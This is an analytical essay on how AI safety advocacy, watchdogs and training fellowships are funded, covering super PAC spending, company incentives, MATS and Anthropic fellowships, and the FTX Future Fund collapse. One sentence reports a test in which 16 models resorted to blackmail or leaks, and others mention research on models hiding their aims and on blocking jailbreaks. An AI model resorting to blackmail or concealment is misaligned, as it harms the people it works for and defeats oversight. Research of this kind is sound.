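The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supported AI safety rules and ran for Congress. Sledge calculates that they spent $21.3 million for or against him, or 42 percent of their primary spending. Bores lost, and both sides then largely withdrew from close races. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election, apparently because voters had become so hostile to data centres and the companies that build them.

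Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that committees friendly to AI companies struggled to turn their money into victories. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The South Carolina bet was worth $4.8 million, and the group behind it had close links to Leading the Future, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry's campaign against regulation.

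Public First has an interest in making that claim, and the elections are weak evidence of what the money can do. Republicans did badly almost everywhere, including in races that had nothing to do with AI. Spending probably matters more in primaries, which have fewer voters and less party loyalty to overcome. Bores's defeat may also deter other legislators from writing AI laws. But Leading the Future succeeded partly by choosing safe candidates. One Montana Republican blamed his primary defeat on $877,000 of its advertisements, but he lost by 30 points.

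Advocates who depend on philanthropy cannot match corporate political spending. Companies can put $100 million into an election, while a nonprofit with a $2 million budget can legally spend only $250,000 on lobbying and nothing on campaigning. It can still do well where knowledge counts for more than advertising, for example by drafting a clause that a busy legislator can use.

### The policies a company would promote

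Anthropic says that the policies it supports are not for its own benefit, because effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic. That may be sincere, but a company doesn't need to be generous to make a gift of this size. Suppose that advocacy costs a, and raises the chance of passing a law by p. The law would cost the company k to obey, and would benefit it by g, for instance by imposing the same precautions on its rivals. On commercial grounds the advocacy is worth paying for if

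p(g − k) > a

If $40 million of advocacy raised the chance of a law by 5 percentage points, the law would need to be worth $800 million to Anthropic for the spending to break even. That is about 5 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. By the same reasoning, the backers of Leading the Future could justify spending $125 million if the state laws they oppose would cost them $2.5 billion. The 5-point figure is invented, but these sums are small compared with the value of the companies involved.

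The inequality gives a rough guide to which policies could attract company money. Export controls on advanced chips are the easiest case, because they cost Anthropic little and hold back its Chinese competitors. Action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, would do the same. Anthropic asks for both. Transparency rules also appeal to a company that already publishes long safety reports, since k is low and its rivals have more to change.

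Anthropic went further in July, calling for independent evaluation, civil penalties and some way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Such a power could be very expensive for Anthropic. The most charitable explanation for the proposal is that the company's leaders believe what they say about the risks. Another is commercial, since a rule that binds every developer would let Anthropic be more careful without losing customers to rivals.

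Some policies have a negative value of g − k for every developer, so no developer would gain by funding advocacy for them. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants to prohibit superintelligence. A developer that funded either campaign would be paying to close its main line of business. Developers would be nearly as reluctant to fund advocacy for unlimited liability for catastrophes, a cap on the size of data centres, or a legal right for outsiders to read a company's internal messages. Advocates of these policies will need money from donors or members.

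Company money could also change the views of advocates who accept it. Even without an order from Anthropic, a group that hopes for a third $20 million might assign its best staff to export controls and postpone work on liability until next year. It would also be badly placed to campaign against Anthropic if the company weakened its own safeguards.

### Members and other interests

Small donors are, strictly speaking, philanthropists, so their membership fees don't count as non-philanthropic funding. But a membership organisation could free advocates from depending on the main funder, which matters almost as much, and its members need not care about the tax deduction.

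The difficulty is getting enough people to give. If all 100,000 people needed for the planned march on Washington also gave $5 a month, they would raise $6 million a year, enough for a serious campaign. If 2 percent did, which seems more realistic for people who have only filled in a form, they would raise $120,000, or roughly one salary with overheads. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies heavily on volunteers, who are well suited to protests. Relying on volunteers would be harder for ControlAI, whose staff brief members of the British parliament one at a time. ControlAI says more than 100 members have endorsed its campaign.

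Members also influence what an organisation works on, and they may prefer a simple demand to a good one. The strongest public feeling about AI in 2026 concerned data centres and jobs, so a group that needed $5 from each of 100,000 people would be tempted to write about electricity bills, even if its founders wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Because members respond to news, income would rise after an attack like the one on Hugging Face and fall in a quiet year.

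Groups outside AI safety already spend their own money to restrain AI companies. Trade unions can lobby without limit and have dues to spend on campaigns for rules about automation. Publishers and record companies sue over the use of their work as training data. These groups' lawsuits and the bills they support could slow AI development or force companies to disclose more about their models, and safety advocates sometimes work alongside them. But a union would be satisfied with job protections for its members, and a publisher with a licence fee, even if the models remained just as dangerous.

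Firms that would profit from a safety law have closer to the right incentive to fund advocacy. Evaluators could pay lobbyists to argue for mandatory audits, as makers of pollution-control equipment have argued for clean air rules. At present the sums would be tiny. If audits became a $10 million market and auditors spent 2 percent of that on lobbying, they would spend $200,000 a year. They would also have more reason to lobby for frequent audits than for accurate ones.

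### Watchdogs and their money

Lobbying rules don't apply to a watchdog that only publishes criticism, so it can operate as an ordinary charity and receive tax-deductible donations. Non-philanthropic funding is harder to get because the people with the strongest interest in its findings are the ones it criticises.

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded in 2024. It tracks changes to AI companies' published policies, and many of these changes would otherwise go unnoticed. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments made under the Biden administration. Anthropic answered that it still stood by them and would make this clearer. A few months later, The Midas Project and another group published "The OpenAI Files", an archive of concerns about OpenAI's governance. Both groups said they had taken no money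 or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI. Refusing such support is sensible for a critic, because OpenAI could easily have dismissed the criticism if a rival had funded it.

In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this part of the law. Any penalty, up to a maximum of $1 million, would go to the state, and The Midas Project would receive nothing.

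SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies on how well they manage risk. It borrows its standards from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and checks whether a company identifies dangers, decides how much risk is tolerable and puts someone in charge of staying below that level. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 35 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. SaferAI also helps write technical standards for AI. This work gives it useful expertise, but also an interest in scoring companies by the standards it favours.

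The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives AI companies letter grades. The institute's staff collect public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems as capable as people. The institute can afford this work because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021, and few critics can hope for a similar gift. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, so using an outside panel is a good way to separate the grades from the campaign, though its staff still choose the questions.

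AI Now, a research institute in New York that studies the power of technology companies, accepts no corporate money. This is a change from 2017, when its two founders started it while working at Google and Microsoft. METR, an evaluator, has a similar rule against taking payment from AI companies. Such rules exclude the funders with the most money and leave a watchdog to compete for grants with everyone else.

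### When a company answers back

Critics of rich companies need money for lawyers as well as researchers. In 2025, during Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his door one evening with a demand for his private messages about the law. He regarded it as an attempt to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

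OpenAI's account is more convincing for some targets than for others. Encode had chosen to enter the case, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Neither reason applies to The Midas Project, which said it had no connection with Musk. An inquiry into Musk's money also doesn't explain a request for messages about a state law. A court can narrow an overly broad subpoena, but somebody has to pay a lawyer to request it. At an illustrative $700 an hour, 60 hours of work would cost $42,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice but which might force a group with two employees to cancel a project.

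Johnston later said the dispute had also made it hard for The Midas Project to buy insurance. This kind of damage lasts longer than the lawsuit. Such disputes can also put off commercial funders, since a business that paid a watchdog for advice would not want its emails disclosed in someone else's court case.

### Could a watchdog sell its findings?

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products since 1936, is the most successful watchdog funded mainly by its customers. It buys the products anonymously in ordinary shops and takes no advertising. Its income is well over $200 million a year, most of it from millions of paying members.

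The comparison with an AI watchdog looks promising at first. At $40 a year, 25,000 subscribers would provide $1 million, which is more than some watchdogs have ever had. The table uses invented figures to show why people would pay for one rating and not the other:

| | Dishwasher ratings | AI safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a year's subscription | $40 | $40 |
| What the reader gains by choosing a better product | $60 | close to $0 |
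| Who benefits if the maker improves | Its customers | Almost everyone |
| Effect of hiding the rating from non-subscribers | More sales | Less pressure on the company |

A Consumer Reports subscriber who buys a better dishwasher keeps the whole benefit. If she moves from a dangerous AI company to a safer one, her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe hardly changes, because the dangerous company still has all its other customers. She might still pay a watchdog out of concern for others, but her subscription would then be a small donation. The problem in the last row is just as serious. A watchdog that wants to embarrass a company has to make its findings public, so it can't reserve them for members as Consumer Reports can with its full ratings.

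Consumer Reports can also buy the products it tests, whereas an AI watchdog can't buy an unreleased model or a record of how its developer handled an engineer's warning. Legal costs are another risk. Bose sued Consumer Reports over a 1970 loudspeaker review, and the case lasted until 1984, when the Supreme Court ruled for Consumer Reports. A watchdog funded by yearly grants might not have been able to pay its lawyers for that long.

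Investors and people who work in the industry are the main buyers of specialist news about AI companies. They pay hundreds of dollars a year for subscriptions to publications whose reporters expose serious misconduct. This reporting is the only part of watchdog work with a proven market, and that market favours stories subscribers can act on, such as a delayed model or a quarrel among executives. It is less likely to support duller work, such as comparing a 40-page safety policy with last year's version, which may show that nothing important has changed.

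Investors could also buy safety ratings, and more of them will want to if the frontier developers list their shares. They already buy ratings of how companies deal with environmental and social problems. MSCI, the largest supplier, earned more than $300 million from its sustainability and climate business in 2024. But its ratings mostly measure the risk to a company's profits, and give less weight to the harm the company does to others. An AI developer could improve such a rating without making its models safer, by buying insurance or persuading a legislature to limit its liability.

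A more aggressive version is to bet against a company's shares before publishing criticism of it. Hindenburg Research made money this way until its founder closed it in 2025. In 2020 it accused the truck maker Nikola of deceiving investors, and a jury later convicted Nikola's founder of fraud. The method provides income for people who look for fraud, but it would suit a safety watchdog much less, because a company can be dangerous and profitable for years, and a critic who gains when the share price falls has a reason to exaggerate.

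Lawsuits can also fund critics. American courts sometimes give part of a class action settlement to nonprofits when dividing it among millions of victims would be impractical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends privacy and free speech online, received $1 million this way from a settlement over Google Buzz, a failed social network. Such awards are irregular and usually follow harm to a large group of identifiable people, whereas work to prevent catastrophes seldom involves victims who can sue.

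Whistleblower rewards are a more regular source of income. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects to people whose original information leads to a large case. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. A small watchdog could fund itself with two or three such rewards a year, but it would depend on companies continuing to break the law and would lose interest in bad conduct that is legal.

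The best funding model may come from California's electricity regulator. When a consumer group contributes substantially to the decision in a case about prices, the regulator can order the power company to pay the group's costs, which the company recovers from its customers. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group in San Francisco, has used these payments for decades to employ lawyers and analysts who oppose price rises. Such a group doesn't need the company's goodwill, and the regulator judges the quality of the group's work rather than the popularity of its conclusions.

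An AI regulator could do the same for groups that challenge a developer's safety claims. This would first require such a regulator to exist and to hold public hearings in which outsiders could take part. The payments arrive after the work, so a new group would need a donor or a loan for the first year or two. A regulator that had grown friendly with the industry could also decide that the industry's critics had contributed very little.

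### Donors with a stake

Watchdogs that avoid company money usually depend on rich donors, and many of the donors who care about AI safety made their money in technology. Critics argue that the field is therefore not really independent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would benefit it, and others have made the same accusation against donors connected to the company. If an Anthropic shareholder funds a group that demands stricter rules, those rules may hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

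The suspicion is reasonable. Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, which the institute's panel later ranked first. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to gain personally from their Anthropic stake, but they still have a reason to hope the company does well, because a higher share price would leave more money to give away.

Defenders can answer that a 501(c)(3) grant is a poor way to make money. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic would gain more from one good quarter of sales than from any plausible effect of a safety rating, and many of the policies these donors favour would burden Anthropic directly. This argument is persuasive about motives, but it doesn't address subtler influence, such as a watchdog hesitating over a harsh report because it might annoy its funder's friends.

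A better test is whether watchdogs treat their donors' companies differently from others. Some evidence suggests they don't. The Midas Project caught Anthropic removing its commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave a D to xAI, whose founder had once been among the institute's largest donors. SaferAI used its own method and also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel put Meta well behind. Honest judges using different criteria could easily disagree like this. The agreement about Anthropic is harder to interpret because both methods reward companies for publishing a lot about safety, as Anthropic does. Readers could judge bias more easily if watchdogs listed their donors' holdings in AI companies next to the grades.

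## Field-building and training programmes

AI companies compete hard for safety researchers, but donors pay for most of the independent programmes that train them. MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, raised about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, none of it from an AI company. Some frontier developers now run their own fellowships, and Anthropic's has grown quickly. These company fellowships are the most promising source of non-philanthropic funding for field-building, although they mostly pay for the kinds of research the companies already do.

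### MATS's accounts

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists its gifts by donor and date, which makes it easy to see how heavily it relies on one of them:

| Source of cash | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
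| Everyone else | $0.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Main funder's share | 65% | 96% |

The 65 percent figure for 2024 may be too low. BERI handled MATS's money until MATS became a separate charity, and some of the money BERI passed on may have originally come from Open Philanthropy.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that price, the $880,000 that MATS received from all its other donors in 2025 would pay for 21 of the about 200 fellows it was training a year.

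The accounts list AI companies only as donors of computing and software. Google gave credits worth about $100,000 in 2025, OpenAI gave $120,000 of access to its products in 2026, and Anthropic gave $35,000 of credits in 2024. Together these donations equal the cost of about six fellows. The companies probably contribute more by letting their researchers mentor. A researcher who costs her employer $500,000 a year and spends a tenth of her time on MATS for 12 weeks contributes about $11,500, so two dozen such mentors would contribute more than the three donations combined.

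MATS says it has supported more than 630 researchers. In 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. For early 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects, and free housing, meals and travel.

MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that about 10 percent have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research. Self-reported figures depend on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes a survey of the first four programmes in which 46 percent of alumni replied, and 78 percent of those worked on alignment or control. The true share was therefore between 36 percent, if none of the others did such work, and 90 percent, if all of them did. A MATS retrospective on 36 people who stayed for an extension in 2024 reported less favourable results. Of these,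 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17 percent had not found a job.

Alumni's achievements also partly reflect selection. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and a programme that accepts one applicant in 18 would have impressive alumni even if its training had no effect.

### Who gains from a trained researcher

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker explained why employers rarely pay for training that is useful at any company. A company that trains someone must pay her as much as its rivals would or lose her to them, so it does better to hire people others have trained.

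Suppose that a place on a fellowship costs T and that a particular employer has a chance h of recruiting the fellow. Sponsoring the place makes sense for that employer only if a recruit is worth more to it, beyond her salary, than

T ÷ h

To break even, an employer paying $40,800 a place would need each recruit to be worth $816,000 if it hired 5 percent of the fellows, but only about $117,000 if it hired 35 percent. A company therefore has much more reason to run its own programme, where it chooses the fellows and gets to know them, than to support MATS.

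Employers already rely on fellowships to find staff. In late 2025, MATS conducted donor-funded interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and gave more weight to a reference from a researcher they knew than to a degree. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. The CV and the reference save employers the trouble of screening candidates, but employers don't pay for either.

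Employers who paid for training might ask for a different programme. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Technical employers mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda, while MATS thinks the field might gain more from people who start new agendas.

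### Fellowships run by frontier developers

Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic says that more than 200 have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35 percent of past fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety. The figures of 25 to 50 percent in its earlier job postings were for job offers rather than hires.

Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months that comes to roughly $127,000 per fellow, or at most about $360,000 for each fellow who joins the company, excluding mentors' time. At those rates, 200 fellows would cost $25 million, which is more than MATS raised in 2025, although earlier cohorts may have cost less.

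Anthropic gets both research and recruits for this money. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and the company made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects and fellows help to shape them, but every project has to fit the company's research priorities.

The programme mainly suits people who can already program well, and prepares them to work at Anthropic or other organisations that run experiments on language models. Applicants need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international.

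OpenAI (2026) is running a smaller experiment, a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include robustness, the oversight of agents and severe misuse. Fellows get a stipend, computing and a mentor, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they will probably learn skills as useful to a university or a nonprofit evaluator as to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI could easily decline to repeat the pilot, since dropping a programme for outsiders is easier than closing a team of employees.

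Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run a comparable safety fellowship, but its employees mentor fellows at MATS. Its Research Ready programme offers undergraduates and recent graduates from under-represented backgrounds paid placements at universities, including the University of Cambridge. These placements cover AI research in general and are more likely to lead to a doctorate than to a safety job.

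Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that provides offices for safety researchers, manages applications as Anthropic's "official recruiting partner" and provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows. It is unclear whether either company pays for this. If either does, the arrangement is the closest existing example of an employer hiring a field-building organisation. Constellation has also received grants from Open Philanthropy, so even the developers' fellowships may rely partly on the main funder.

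### Doctorates at public expense

Governments already pay for some doctoral training in AI safety. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's main research funder, supports a centre for "safe and trusted AI" at King's College London and Imperial College London, and another at York on the safety of autonomous systems. In 2023 it announced £117 million for 12 AI doctoral centres, including York's.

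A doctorate gives people several years to work on questions too difficult for a 12-week fellowship. It mainly prepares them for universities, government laboratories and industries such as transport and health care, where safety engineering is long established. However, the subject can be far removed from the risks of frontier models. The London centre was set up around symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit rules, whereas language models store what they learn in billions of numbers. A four-year degree also takes too long to help evaluators who need staff within a year.

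Doctorates and fellowships often serve the same people. In the 2024 MATS extension, 22 percent of fellows were pursuing a doctorate. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, from ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, includes a student who was about to finish his degree at the London centre and presumably wanted something from ERA that the degree had not given him.

A government can also sponsor individual trainees. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a Cambridge engineering student from Singapore fully funded by that country's AI safety institute. Small countries could use such sponsorship to train officials and evaluators without setting up their own programmes. In the United States, public money has become less reliable. Apart Research, a nonprofit that trains researchers, complained in 2025 that cuts to science funding had sent more applicants to private donors.

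### Charging fellows or their employers

A fellowship could charge tuition, but this would be a big change for people who are now paid to attend. MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend in summer 2026. If Kidd's figure includes the stipend, ending the stipend would still leave about $26,000 to recover from each fellow. Some people would pay that for a good chance of a job at a frontier developer, but far fewer would pay it to become a watchdog or an agent foundations researcher.

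Letting fellows pay after they find a job would help those without savings. BloomTech, an American coding school, used to take 17 percent of its graduates' income for two years, up to $30,000. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that it had advertised job placement rates of 71 to 86 percent when its internal figures were closer to 50 percent. A fellowship that depended on such payments would have the same incentive to exaggerate, and its outcomes would be even harder to check if no one else surveyed its alumni.

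Employers could instead pay a placement fee, as many do when a recruitment agency finds them someone. Here is an illustrative example with a fee of 20 percent of the first year's salary:

| Where 100 fellows go | Number | Salary | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 30 | $350,000 | $2.1 million |
| Nonprofits and governments | 50 | $130,000 | $1.3 million |
| Elsewhere | 20 | any | none |

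At $40,800 each, the 100 places would cost $4.1 million, so fees of $3.4 million would nearly cover them. But the nonprofits would have to pay their fees out of grants, often from the programme's own main funder. Fees from developers alone would cover about half the cost. The programme would also receive $70,000 for each fellow who joined a developer but only $26,000 for each who joined a nonprofit, which would surely affect whom it admitted.

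Developers could also easily avoid the fee. A fellow's papers are public, her mentor may already work for a developer, and she can apply for a job there without an introduction.

Sponsorship works better for short events. Apart Research holds weekend research hackathons and lets organisations commission one on a chosen subject. METR used this to get hundreds of test tasks and look for people to hire, and Goodfire had participants try out its interpretability tools. Apart says a hackathon for more than 300 people costs about $12,500, which a company could pay from its marketing budget. These events can introduce engineers to evaluation or interpretability and to potential employers, but a weekend is too short to train a researcher. METR is also funded mainly by donations, so its sponsorship is indirectly philanthropic.

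### Apart Research's shortfall

Apart Research had income from commissions and sponsors, but its funding was still due to run out in June 2025. It asked the public for $954,800 to keep eight staff and its programmes going for a year. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a past donor wondered how this could have happened. With 21 days left, the appeal had raised $346 on Manifund, one of several places where people could give.

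Apart's leaders said that the Long-Term Future Fund, which they had confidently expected to support them again, had turned them down because it was short of money. Open Philanthropy had given less than they hoped. Grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get from foundations and some companies, but these did not pay for Apart's wider work of finding and training people around the world. The leaders could name only three established funders for that work: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF.

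Apart said it had mistakenly expected its income to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and had assumed that more money would come as AI advanced. It said it should have found out which of its funders were running short, spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, and told more people about its work. It also said it should have looked for donors outside AI safety, though it thought such donors usually take two years to win over. The expectation of growth seems the most important mistake, because Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous year and its new budget was 40 percent higher. None of its remedies involved charging the employers that hire its alumni.

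Apart survived at about half its former size. By November 2025 it had around four full-time staff and said it could not support all its qualified applicants. Its co-founder Esben Kran had stepped down as chief executive. During the appeal, Apart had said he was building a for-profit sister organisation, Seldon, whose start-up programme Luthien later joined. Apart continued to run hackathons, including one with BlueDot Impact that had more than 1,000 participants. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, so Apart still benefited indirectly from the main funder's money.

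### What company fellowships leave out

Fellowships run by AI developers make some independent training less necessary. A good engineer who wants to study jailbreaks can get a larger stipend from Anthropic than from MATS. The fellowship does not necessarily exclude subjects that are awkward for the company, since Anthropic's fellows worked on the test in which 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks. Almost two-thirds of past fellows have not joined Anthropic, so the company is also paying to train people for other employers.

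MATS also has ties to the developers, which employ many of its mentors. In 2024, MATS reported that a few alumni had gone on to Anthropic to work on pretraining, which helps make models more capable.

The stronger argument for independent programmes is that they offer a wider choice of subjects and employers. MATS fellows can work with mentors from UK AISI, METR or the policy research institute GovAI. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track on biosecurity and another for people who want to found organisations or do field-building. An AI developer has little reason to train someone to run a watchdog, campaign for limits on the developer's computing power or spend years researching the definition of an agent.

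Anthropic's programme has also broadened, partly into areas less related to safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, which are both useful for building stronger models, as well as a track in economics and policy. The pilot was for "AI safety research", while the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes the aim as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". If companies became the main funders of field-building, more of the training could shift this way without anyone deciding to abandon safety.

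Companies are also unlikely to solve the shortage of generalists who can run projects and organisations, which Kairos (2026), another training nonprofit, considers the field's worst. Would-be researchers are plentiful. Kairos's part-time research programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, although many of the additional applications were weaker. A frontier developer can recruit experienced managers from other technology companies and gains nothing by training managers for nonprofits. Coefficient Giving is paying for this training instead, by giving $50 million over two years to Kairos, which had only three staff at the start of 2026.

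## What a withdrawal of the main funder would select for

If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, the work with other sources of money would survive best, which may not be the most important work. This scenario is hypothetical, but simple arithmetic can show roughly how it would change the field. Other funders have left in recent years, and their departures provide some evidence for checking the arithmetic.

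### Estimating the remaining budget

After a donor leaves, an agenda's yearly budget is

new budget = old budget × (1 − d + r)

where d is the share of the old budget that the departing donor paid, and r is the share that other payers replace. Suppose that three agendas each have $10 million a year and get 20, 50 and 90 percent of it from the same donor. If nobody replaces the donor's money, they are left with $8 million, $5 million and $1 million. Each began with a third of the total, but they now have 57, 36 and 7 percent of it, although nobody has judged any of them to be better or worse than before.

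The result also depends on how much of the lost funding other payers replace. The table shows three cases, in which they replace none of it, half of each agenda's loss, or a share that falls from 80 percent for the agenda least dependent on the main funder to 10 percent for the most dependent.

| Donor's share of a $10 million budget (illustrative) | No replacement | Half of each loss replaced | 80%, 50% and 10% replaced |
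|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.0 million | $9.0 million | $9.6 million |
| 50% | $5.0 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 90% | $1.0 million | $5.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Total | $14.0 million | $22.0 million | $19.0 million |

An agenda often relies on one donor because nobody else wants to pay for it, so the last column is probably the most realistic. The three agendas in that column keep 63 percent of their combined money, but the most dependent one loses 81 percent.

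A high d doesn't always mean a low r. MATS received 96 percent of its cash from the main funder in 2025, but AI companies want the researchers it trains and might pay for some places if the program were about to close. An equally dependent watchdog could expect much less help.

Advance notice matters too, because new payers take time to find. Apart Research thought donors outside AI safety usually take two years to win over. Suppose the most dependent agenda could replace half of its lost funding, with the new money growing evenly over two years. Its yearly income would fall overnight from $10 million to $1 million and then climb to $5.5 million. To spend $5.5 million a year throughout, it would need another $4.5 million, equal to six months of its former donor's giving. A parting grant of that size would let it shrink once and then hold steady. Without the grant, it would have to dismiss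 almost everyone, and many would have other jobs by the time it could hire again.

Many of Coefficient Giving's recent grants cover two or three years. If it withdrew but still paid the later instalments, those grantees would have a long time to adjust before their grants ended.

### What the totals would hide

The calculation so far shows how a withdrawal would select between agendas. A withdrawal would also select between questions within an agenda, between legal forms, and between findings that payers welcome and those they don't.

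For example, suppose interpretability researchers lose $10 million in donations. Half of it paid for making models more reliable, and half for finding out whether a model could hide its aims. Companies might replace $4 million of the reliability money but only $0.5 million of the rest. The agenda would recover 45 percent of its loss, but 89 percent of the new money would go to reliability. A count of interpretability papers might show only a modest decline, so it is better to apply the formula to each question separately.

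Some AI safety work is already moving from nonprofits to companies, even while donations are growing. Apollo Research became a company partly because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a nonprofit. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure run a 12-week programme in Berkeley that encourages founders to start companies. They point out that charities can buy services from companies and invest in them, so a company could also benefit from the donations they expect from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. If they are right, a company's founders can approach both investors and donors. A withdrawal of the main funder would make forming a company more attractive, but doing so wouldn't help an organisation with nothing to sell.

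Selection between findings would be the hardest to notice. An evaluator might publish ten reports a year with donors' money and then, after the donors leave, write ten private reports a year for AI companies at the same total price. Its budget, staff and methods would be unchanged, and its loss under the formula would be zero, but the public would no longer learn what it found.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

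Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed a foundation whose Future Fund launched in February 2022 and quickly became an important donor to AI safety. In its first four months, the fund made 262 grants totalling $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, a machine-compiled page whose figures are best treated as approximate. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The fund's team resigned, and Fortune (2022) reported that they expected it to be unable to honour many of its grants. Longterm Wiki estimates that about $160 million in promised grants across all causes were never paid.

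Many grantees also had to worry about money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators reclaim some of its past payments for creditors. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a rule covering payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. Fraudulent-transfer rules reach back at least two years, which covered every grant the Future Fund had made. The deadline for filing these claims was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so a grantee could spend two years unsure whether it could safely use the money.

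Small recipients of FTX money had some protection because they were not worth suing. FTX's administrators settled with Effective Ventures, a charity that had passed some of its FTX money on to others. According to a comment in *Habryka's Quick takes*, the settlement papers described litigation against many of the smaller recipients as uneconomical.

Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven, was large enough to sue. It had received about $4 million from FTX. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, says that it returned around half of the money and spent another 15 percent of the original amount on legal fees. That comes to about $2.6 million, and Lightcone had already spent most of the grants when FTX collapsed. The formula would need another term for repayments to cover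 a case like this.

Jaan Tallinn and an associated company provided $1.7 million for the settlement, but much of it was an advance on his future donations. He gives through SFF, and Lightcone would receive only half of what SFF later recommended for it until the withheld half totaled $1.29 million. One donor's collapse therefore also reduced what Lightcone could expect from another.

Better-known grantees usually had other supporters. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from the Future Fund in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group whose evaluation team later became METR, had received $1.25 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. It promised to return the money and continued operating.

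Individuals with a single grant were in a weaker position. Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on helping some of them change careers. It also invited applications from organisations that had lost FTX money, but judged them by its usual standard. Open Philanthropy said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would raise that standard for its giving, so groups that had never taken money from FTX could miss out on grants too. Redwood's support from Open Philanthropy fell to $5.3 million in 2023, though this may only reflect when its grants started.

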